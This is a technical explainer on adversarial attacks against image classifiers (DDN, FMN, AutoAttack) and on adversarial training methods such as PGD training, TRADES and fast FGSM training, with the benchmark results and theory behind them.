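Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), the l2 attack by Rony and colleagues, needs no penalty constant. It uses the gradient to choose the perturbation's direction, and the network's current answer to choose its length. Each iteration does the following:

1. Add to δ a gradient step of fixed length α.
2. Reduce ε by 5% if the current image already fools the network, or raise it by 5% if it does not.
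3. Rescale δ to length exactly ε, then clip the image to valid pixel values.

PGD only shortens perturbations that are too long, but DDN also stretches short ones. Near the boundary, DDN's ε alternates between lengths that succeed and lengths that fail. On the two-pixel classifier, a perturbation of length 0.203 fools the network, so DDN reduces ε by 5% to 0.193, which fails, and then raises it by 5% to 0.2025, which succeeds. Each pair of changes multiplies the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful lengths gradually approach the minimum of 0.2.

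The 5% is based on how image files store pixels. DDN starts with ε = 1, and 100 reductions of 5% bring it down to about 1.5/255, small enough to find an error caused by changing one colour value by one level. The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

DDN needs far less computation than Carlini and Wagner's penalty search. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 steps of DDN took 4.7 seconds and found perturbations with an average l2 norm of 0.150. Carlini and Wagner's attack, with nine values of c, took 1,793 seconds and averaged 36,009 gradient computations per image, and its perturbations had an average norm of 0.154. On MNIST, DDN's perturbations after 100 steps were about 4% longer than Carlini and Wagner's. DDN is also fast enough to generate adversarial examples during training.

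### FMN: a moving budget in any norm

Forcing every perturbation to length ε works less well in other norms, where it restricts the attack's search for a good direction. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, instead let the perturbation lie anywhere inside the ball. Their attack, FMN, works in l2 and l-infinity, and in two norms that favour changing few pixels. At each step it updates ε by one of three rules:

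- If it has not yet found an adversarial example, it sets ε to the perturbation's current norm plus margin / (dual norm of the margin's gradient).
- If it has found one before but the current image is not adversarial, it raises ε by a small percentage.
- If the current image is adversarial, it lowers ε by a small percentage, and further if necessary so that ε does not exceed the smallest successful norm so far.

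The fraction in the first rule is the earlier distance formula for linear classifiers. FMN uses it as an estimate and recalculates it as the attack proceeds.

After updating ε, FMN takes a gradient step to lower the margin, projects onto the new ball and clips the pixels. It divides the gradient by its l2 length even when attacking in l-infinity, so the step keeps the gradient's direction, unlike PGD's sign step. The step length and the percentage change in ε both shrink during the run to damp the swings across the boundary.

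Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, six of them trained to be robust. It came within 10% of its final l-infinity norm after 5 to 22 forward passes. In l2 it took 7 to 190 passes, the most being on a network trained with interval bound propagation, a method used in certified training. Pintor and colleagues suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients around the original images hinder the attack's first steps on some robust networks.

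Later work has modified both parts of the algorithm. *HO-FMN* (2024) searches for the best combination of loss, optimiser and step-size schedule, and starts with no limit on ε so that the attack can explore freely. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) puts FMN's moving budget into Auto-PGD. The attack keeps Auto-PGD's checkpoints but restarts from the smallest adversarial perturbation it has found instead of the point with the highest loss.

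### What AutoAttack combines

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with Auto-PGD, runs four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with the targeted DLR loss.

The third is FAB, a minimum-norm attack from Croce and Hein's earlier paper, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). FAB uses the logits and their gradients at the current point to approximate the boundary between two classes as a flat surface. It then finds two valid images on that surface, the one nearest the current point and the one nearest the original image. Its next point is a weighted average of the two, pushed slightly beyond the surface. Whenever the network misclassifies the new point, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original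 and continues from there. FAB has no step size, and rescaling the logits does not affect its result because the distance to the surface is a ratio of logits to gradients.

The fourth component, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. It changes square patches of the image at random positions, keeping the perturbation near the edge of the allowed set, and accepts a change if the network's outputs show that it helped.

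Square Attack is useful when gradients are misleading whichever loss is used. On one CIFAR-10 network whose output jumps abruptly as the input changes, FAB left accuracy at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. The targeted version of Auto-PGD reduced it to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%. Together the four attacks reduced it to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

Two of the components are targeted attacks that run once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. In CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class. In tests outside MNIST, the targeted DLR attack gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks than an untargeted one with five restarts. Targeting classes also limits FAB's computation, since the untargeted version needs a gradient for every class.

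The cost of AutoAttack follows from these settings. One query is a single forward or backward pass. An Auto-PGD step takes two, and a FAB step takes three because it also checks the network's answer at the new point. For an image that survives all four attacks, the totals are:

| Component | Runs × steps | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 × 100 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 × 100 | 1,800 |
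| FAB, targeted | 9 × 100 | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 × 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All four | | about 9,700 |

AutoAttack runs its component attacks in sequence and drops each image once an attack has fooled the network, so the average number of queries per image depends on how robust the network is. Scionis and colleagues measured about 190 queries per image on networks with almost no robustness, where the first attack nearly always succeeds. The highest l2 average was 7,566 queries, on a network with 77.1% robust accuracy, and the highest l-infinity average was about 6,700.

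This much computation is reasonable for evaluating a finished network once, but training has to attack every image again each time it comes up, because the weights have changed since the last attack. The seven-step PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 training takes 14 queries per image. AutoAttack would take up to about 700 times as many, and the number would rise as the network became more robust. AutoAttack is also poorly suited to the min-max objective, which calls for a perturbation with a high loss on every image. It would spend much of its computation looking for any error on images that are hard to attack, and FAB is designed to stop just across the boundary.

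## How is an attack built into the training loop?

Adversarial training replaces each training image with a perturbed version that an attack has just computed against the current network. Ordinary training works through the data in small groups called batches and adjusts the weights after each one. For each batch, adversarial training does the following:

1. Hold the weights θ fixed. For every image x with label y, pick a random starting perturbation inside the ε-ball and run K steps of PGD to raise the loss L(θ, x + δ, y).
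2. Hold the perturbations fixed. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss at x + δ with respect to the weights.
3. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

The labels stay the same, so the network learns to give the perturbed image its original label. Step 1 needs care in code, because an attack can change the running statistics of batch-normalisation layers even while the weights are fixed.

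Each image gets only one PGD run per update, without the restarts that help in testing. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting during training, because the image gets a new random start the next time it is used. Over 100 epochs (passes through the data), PGD attacks each image from 100 starting points. These runs differ somewhat from 100 restarts because the weights change between them and each update uses a single run rather than the best of several.

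### What it costs

Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass, and so does the weight update. Training with a K-step attack therefore takes K + 1 forward-backward passes per update, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues needed 8 per update on CIFAR-10, where they used a seven-step attack, and 41 on MNIST, where they used 40 steps.

This simple count is somewhat too high. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, point out that a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass if it computes only the image's gradient, and about twice as much if it computes the weights' gradients. An ordinary update then takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes. Ten attack steps add the equivalent of 20 more, for a total of 23, which is 7.7 times as much as an ordinary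 update instead of 11 times.

### The 2017 experiments

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven attack steps of size 2/255 scored 87.3% on unaltered test images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 46.8% under 30-step PGD with the margin loss. Compared with ordinary training of the same architecture, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 points and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by about 42 points.

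The MNIST results were much better. After adversarial training, a small network with two convolutional layers and one large fully connected layer reached 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits, compared with 99.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was still 89.3%.

Part of that success comes from the dataset. Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network and found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of those three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter thresholds each pixel, which, like the cut at 0.5 described earlier, removes most of the effect of an attack with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy dropped sharply once the test budget slightly exceeded 0.3, which is consistent with thresholds tuned to the training budget. On CIFAR-10, where this kind of thresholding is not available as a defense, accuracy fell more smoothly as ε grew.

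Network size mattered more than it does in ordinary training. A robust classifier has to give the same answer across a whole box around each image, and a boundary that goes around all those boxes is more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. On MNIST, PGD training made the smallest networks predict the same class for every input, even though ordinary training turned the same networks into accurate classifiers. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times wider:

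| | Standard width | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered test images | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| PGD training, unaltered test images | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| PGD training, test images under 20-step PGD | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| PGD training, loss on the perturbed training images | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

In the last row, the wider network fitted its perturbed training images almost perfectly but still failed on more than half of the perturbed test images. The optimisation had worked, at least against the attack used in training, but the resulting robustness did not carry over well to new images.

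### TRADES: attacking the change in the output

In the basic method, the attack and the weight update share one loss, and the network never trains on unaltered images. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability. As *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing* sets it out, TRADES minimises the average over training images of

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x), p(x + δ) ),

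where p(x) is the list of class probabilities that softmax produces for image x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's predicted probabilities on the original and perturbed images is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. If a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the perturbed one, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

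The first term of the TRADES loss trains the network to classify the unaltered image correctly. The attack works only on the second term and doesn't use the label. It searches for the perturbation that changes the network's output most, whether or not the original output was right. If the network already misclassifies an image, a PGD attack on cross-entropy pushes the output further from the correct label, while the TRADES attack pushes it away from the network's own wrong answer. The constant β sets how much ordinary accuracy the trainer is willing to give up for stability. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, use β = 5.

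The divergence in TRADES is at its minimum on the unaltered image, where its gradient is zero, so the attack has to start from a different point. TRADES also needs the network's output on both the original and the altered version of each image, which adds computation. Bartoldson and colleagues count an update with ten attack steps as equivalent to 27 forward passes, nine times the computation of an ordinary update.

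### Robust overfitting

Adversarially trained image classifiers often become less robust if training goes on too long, whereas ordinary ones usually tolerate long training fairly well. Rice and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and named it robust overfitting. Typically, robust accuracy on test images jumps when the trainer first cuts the learning rate (the size of each weight update), then declines for the rest of training, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

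*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) measured the decline on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a mid-sized network. For each training method, it tested the checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that did best on held-out images and the one from the end of training. The table shows the lowest result from five attacks. MART is a relative of TRADES that gives more weight to images the network gets wrong.

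| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 44.81% | 41.12% |

Over the same period, the PGD-trained network's accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 83.71% to 83.21%, so someone watching that number alone would have missed the problem. Accuracy under attack dropped by 6.8 points when measured with ten-step PGD but by 1.7 points with Auto-PGD, so a single attack gives a poor idea of the size of the drop.

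The usual remedy for overfitting is to set some images aside, attack them regularly during training and keep the checkpoint that scores best on them. More training data should also help, because training repeatedly on the same images makes overfitting worse. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but image generators can now supply hundreds of millions more.

### How far scale has taken it

Bartoldson and colleagues used such generators to study how far adversarial training can go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The recipe was ten PGD steps of size 2/255 with the TRADES loss. To the results they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the test loss under attack from the number of weights N and the number of training images D:

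loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is what would remain if both were unlimited. The exponents α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the step size and the TRADES constant. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones.

According to the fitted law, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same training budget, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point above the old record. With a larger budget, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images. The 2017 score was only 45.8%, even though it came from a weaker test than AutoAttack.

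The same law predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The record network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of up to a billion, and its exact numbers deserve little trust. It is safer to conclude that current methods improve only slowly with scale, because the experiments themselves already show this.

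To find out why there might be a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong, either without an attack or after AutoAttack changed them. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning the original label no longer described what the image showed. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

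The norm-ball definition of an adversarial example assumes that no allowed change alters the true label. At 8/255, this assumption apparently fails for at least 7% of CIFAR-10 test images when the attack targets a network so robust that fooling it requires a change people can also see. A perfect score on this benchmark would then be undesirable as well as unattainable, because the network would have to label an image a horse when it now looks like something else. Preliminary results in the same study suggest that training attacks also create images that no longer match their labels, in which case adversarial training trains the network on some wrong labels.

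Dropping the invalid images raises the record network's score to 79.49%. This slightly overstates the network's performance, because the raters checked only images it had got wrong. The human benchmark is also weak, since it relies on only three raters, all of whom worked on the study, but the main finding does not depend on the exact count.

Since the scaling-law study, the record has risen by only about 1.5 percentage points on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks robust classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 analysis of the leaderboard's entries, lists 98 networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, none published after 2024. The best is a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse, by Amini and colleagues, which reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images. Better networks may exist that nobody has submitted.

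Bunzel is mainly interested in how much ordinary accuracy a network loses when it is made robust, which papers on robustness seldom report. The last column below compares each robust network with published results for the same architecture after ordinary training, where such results exist.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy, AutoAttack | Mean loss in ordinary accuracy |
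|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

These averages mix old networks with new ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the l-infinity group average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, still nearly six points below the best ordinary classifier.

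### Danskin's theorem

The algorithm used to train all of these networks treats the perturbation as a constant in step 2, although the attack computed it using the current weights. When the weights change, the worst perturbation can change too, so lowering the loss at the old perturbation might leave the worst-case loss unchanged or even raise it.

Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s. For one image, write the worst-case loss as

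φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y).

The theorem assumes that S is closed and bounded, which norm balls are, and that L has a gradient with respect to θ that varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then, as the weights start to move in a direction h, φ changes at the rate

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h · ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights and δ* runs over every perturbation that attains the maximum at θ. If there is only one such perturbation, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals the gradient of L with δ* held constant. Step 2 computes exactly that. Intuitively, a very small change in the weights leaves the same perturbation on top, or one so close to it that the difference doesn't matter.

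Neural networks break the theorem's assumptions in several ways. Many use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, so the loss has kinks where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues replied that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires a perturbation that exactly maximizes the loss.

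PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Suppose the loss is θδ, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and the gradient with respect to the weight is 1. An attack that stopped at δ = 0 would give a gradient of 0, and training would stall although the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues answered that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller set around it, so Danskin's theorem applies to an attacker confined to that set. This is correct, but it shows only that the update makes progress against an attacker confined to part of the ball, and that part may change at the next update. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply to inexact attacks, and relies on the good results instead.

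### The counterexample

Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary stating that if the gradient at any loss-maximizing perturbation is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss, even if other perturbations tie for the maximum. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false when there are ties.

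Their counterexample uses the same loss, θδ, and Cevher works through it in the lecture slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update moves θ to −η, where η is the learning rate. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to η, however small η is.

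The original proof correctly showed that moving along the gradient raises φ, but its last step, that moving the opposite way lowers φ, does not follow. It would follow if φ were smooth, but φ has a corner wherever maximisers tie, and at a corner it can rise in both directions.

In this example θ = 0 is already the best possible weight, but a step can also go wrong when the weights can still be improved. Suppose the loss is 2δθ₁ + θ₂, so that the worst case is 2|θ₁| + θ₂, and both weights start at zero. All perturbations again give the same loss. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is (2, 1), and a step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (−0.2, −0.1), which raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Lowering only θ₂ by 0.1 would have reduced it to −0.1.

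Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds the better step by using more than one perturbation. The gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Their average is (0, 1), so a step against it changes only θ₂. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi generally takes a finite set of adversarial examples and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

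How much this matters depends on how often maximisers tie. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network, but near-ties look common. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points reach very similar losses at points about as far apart as random points in the ball. Near a tie, the theorem holds only for very small steps. In the two-weight example with θ₁ = 0.01 and θ₂ = 0, the worst perturbation is unique and the worst-case loss is 0.02. A learning rate of 0.005 lowers the loss to −0.005, but 0.1 overshoots the corner and raises it to 0.28.

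However, training can still converge when some steps raise the loss. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) treats adversarial training as a subgradient method, a standard way to minimise functions with corners. When such a method minimises |θ|, for instance, the weight θ jumps back and forth across zero, but it settles down if the learning rate shrinks over time. If the loss is a convex function of the weights, standard results show that the remaining error after t updates shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and the argument also assumes an exact attack. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves convergence for approximate attacks, but assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have.

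*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that adversarial training may never settle, even for a linear classifier, if the attacker and trainer take turns playing the best response to each other's last move. This can happen even though the game has a stable solution that is robust. The proof does not apply directly to the usual algorithm, which takes only a small training step before it attacks again.

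PGD training has stronger support from experiments than from theory. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation gained robustness faster early in training with DDi than with PGD. With ReLU and batch normalisation, which most practical networks used, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. Danskin's theorem makes step 2 plausible but does not prove that it works. The main evidence is that the loss on perturbed training images falls steadily and that the finished networks withstand attacks much stronger than the ones they trained against.

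### Does a higher loss mean more errors?

Robey and colleagues object to the min-max formulation itself. The quantity of interest is classification error, but the trainer and the attacker both optimize cross-entropy instead. This is sound for the trainer because a misclassified example always has a loss of at least 0.69, so lowering the loss far enough removes errors. But raising the loss doesn't guarantee that the attacker will cause an error.

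Their example compares two outputs that an attack might reach. With ten classes, and the correct one listed first, it could look like this:

| | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.11, 0.09, then 0.10 eight times | 2.21 | right |
| Output B | 0.49, 0.51, then zeros | 0.71 | wrong |

An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks A and misses the adversarial example at B. The problem grows with the number of classes K, because a correctly classified input can have a loss of almost log K. With two classes the problem disappears, since cross-entropy then depends only on the margin.

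Robey and colleagues' solution gives the trainer and the attacker different goals, so one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss (a non-zero-sum game). The trainer still minimises cross-entropy, but the attacker minimises the margin. They prove that if the smallest margin in the ball is negative, the perturbation that attains it is an adversarial example, and otherwise none exists. For each wrong class, their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), searches for a perturbation that raises that class's logit above the correct class's. It then keeps the most successful result.

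In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora use a similar split for two classes. Their attacker maximises a "reflected" loss that never exceeds the error count, whereas cross-entropy lies above it. For a margin m, the usual loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) and its reflection is −log(1 + exp(m)). Both rise as the margin falls, but on confidently classified images the reflected loss keeps a strong gradient while the gradient of the usual loss approaches zero. This change let them prove that both the attack and the training converge for two-layer networks on linearly separable data.

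The objection is right about attacks but overstated for training, where Robey and colleagues write that the usual formulation "voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers". If the highest cross-entropy anywhere in the ball is below 0.69, no perturbation in the ball causes an error. The share of images that an attacker can turn into errors is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.69, so lowering that loss lowers an upper bound on the error rate. Output A in the example is consistent with this bound, because its worst-case loss of 2.21 is above 0.69 and so doesn't guarantee that the image is safe. BETA's objective gives a tighter bound, since the loss at the smallest margin cannot exceed the highest loss in the ball. Both bounds hold only if the attack finds the true optimum, and changing the loss does not make that search easier in the worst case.

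The measured difference between the two losses is modest. At the best checkpoint of Robey and colleagues' PGD-trained network, accuracy was 45.91% under 40 steps of cross-entropy PGD and 43.64% under ten steps of BETA. On nine of the strongest RobustBench networks, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack. The targeted version of Auto-PGD, which already attacks one wrong class at a time, did at least as well as BETA with the same number of steps.

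BETA's clearest advantage as a training method is that it seems to prevent robust overfitting. With ten steps per class, its lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks was 44.32% at the best checkpoint and 44.12% at the end of training, while PGD training fell from 43.64% to 39.45%. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from using the wrong attack objective, but their comparison doesn't isolate the objective. On CIFAR-10, BETA attacks nine wrong classes separately, so it takes 90 steps per image against ten for PGD, and this stronger attack may account for some of the benefit. With five steps per class, or 45 per image, BETA training also avoided most of the decline, but its best checkpoint reached only 41.44%, about two points below PGD training with early stopping.

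## How strong must the attack used in training be?

The attack takes up most of the compute in adversarial training, and the obvious way to reduce this is to replace PGD with a single FGSM step. Mądry and colleagues tried this in 2017. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM examples at 8/255, classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD. A narrower network scored 90.9% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

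Both networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered images, where their accuracy was 90.3% and 87.4%. By the end of training, FGSM was making the images easier to classify, so training on its output did not improve robustness.

### A step that jumps over the error

A single pixel is enough to show how this can happen. Let the perturbation δ range from −1 to 1, so that ε = 1, and let the margin be

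|δ − 0.4| − 0.1.

The margin is 0.3 at δ = 0 and is negative only between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.5. At δ = 0 it falls as δ increases, so both attacks increase δ. FGSM takes the full step to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.5, and finds no error. PGD with a step size of 0.2 moves to δ = 0.2 and then to δ = 0.4, where the margin is −0.1 and the classifier makes an error.

FGSM stepped in the right direction but went too far. Its example is easier than the original, with a margin of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and training on it does nothing to remove the dip at 0.4. A network can achieve a low FGSM training loss because it is robust, with a positive margin throughout the ball, or because its gradient at the starting point leads the attack to a point where the loss is low, even though the margin may be negative elsewhere in the ball.

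When the perturbation budget is small enough, the loss is often close to linear across the whole ball, and Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable training attack in that case.

### Random starts

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, made single-step training work at 8/255 by starting the attack at a random δ in the l-infinity ball. The attack then takes one sign step of size α and clips the result to the budget. In the one-pixel example with α = 1.25, it finds an error whenever the start lies between −0.95 and −0.75, which happens 10% of the time. With α = 2, it always ends at −1 or 1 and never finds an error.

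The CIFAR-10 results followed the same pattern. The test was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
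| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that FGSM training with a random start is as effective as PGD training. Its robust accuracy matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD, but the last row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same accelerated training schedule for PGD as for FGSM. On that schedule, PGD training gave 4.6 points higher robust accuracy and took more than five times as long.

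Wong and colleagues also named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, and unlike in robust overfitting, it drops on the training images too. A trainer can save part of a failing run by regularly testing the network on a small batch attacked with PGD and stopping when accuracy drops. With plain FGSM, this gave a network with 38.86% accuracy under PGD but only 71.14% on unaltered images.

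Wong and colleagues used an exact verifier to test whether FGSM training with random starts makes networks robust or only makes PGD fail to find their adversarial examples. They trained two small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, one with FGSM and one with PGD, and verified them at 0.1. The verifier proved 96.8% of test images robust for the FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. It was too slow to finish at 0.3, so the proof covers only small networks at a third of their training budget.

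### Why randomness helps, and where it stops

Random starts are a limited remedy. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), random starts raised the largest perturbation at which FGSM training works on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by exposing the network to perturbations from the whole ball, whereas plain FGSM always ends at a corner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and moving each perturbation to a corner before training on it. The network's accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners does no harm if the corners are well chosen.

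Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Some of the step goes into undoing the random start, and clipping removes some of the rest. If the step is 1.25ε, the average l2 length is at most

√(−1.25³/6 + 1.25²/2 + 1/3) ≈ 0.89

times that of a full FGSM step, as if ε were about 7/255 instead of 8/255. The linear approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. For a step of 2ε the same formula gives 1, so the shortening disappears, and this is the step size at which the random-start run in the table collapsed.

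Andriushchenko and Flammarion then dropped the random start and shortened the step. Training with FGSM from the original image with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full step. All three runs used early stopping.

A later method, N-FGSM, uses even more noise by drawing the starting point from a range wider than the budget, and it adjusts the step size to match (Pan and Yao, 2026, *FastAT Benchmark*). In that paper's CIFAR-10 tests, N-FGSM averaged 47.77% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ordinary random starts averaged 43.09% and varied much more between runs. Training time was almost the same for both. A wider starting range does not obviously make the perturbation shorter, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

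### Keeping the gradient aligned

With or without a random start, FGSM can only work while the gradient at one point has roughly the same direction as the gradients in the rest of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradients at the original image and at a random point in the ball. It is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 when the two gradients are unrelated.

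In one FGSM run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. An untrained network of the same design had an alignment of about 0.85, which helps explain why single-step training works at first.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small random noise, and setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

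Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))),

where η is a random perturbation, the gradients are with respect to the input, and λ sets the strength. At 16/255, FGSM training scored 0.00% under PGD with or without random starts, and 28.88% with GradAlign. The drawback is speed. Because the penalty itself contains gradients, reducing it requires differentiating through a backward pass, and training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

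GradAlign may also depend on the rest of the training recipe. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that it collapsed in all three runs at 16/255. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255 with any single-step method. At 6/255, the network trained with a random start collapsed to 0.1% while the one trained with plain FGSM reached 20.6%, the reverse of the usual order. They did not repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this could be chance.

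### A collapse, batch by batch

Most training logs record one measurement per epoch, and at that resolution the collapse looks sudden. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), Pan trained a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Each time, Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after every update and so mostly reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or five epochs.

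Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the direction of the training attack and that of a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00. More frequent measurements showed an early warning sign, a drop in the cosine from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD fell. Images with small margins tended to fail first.

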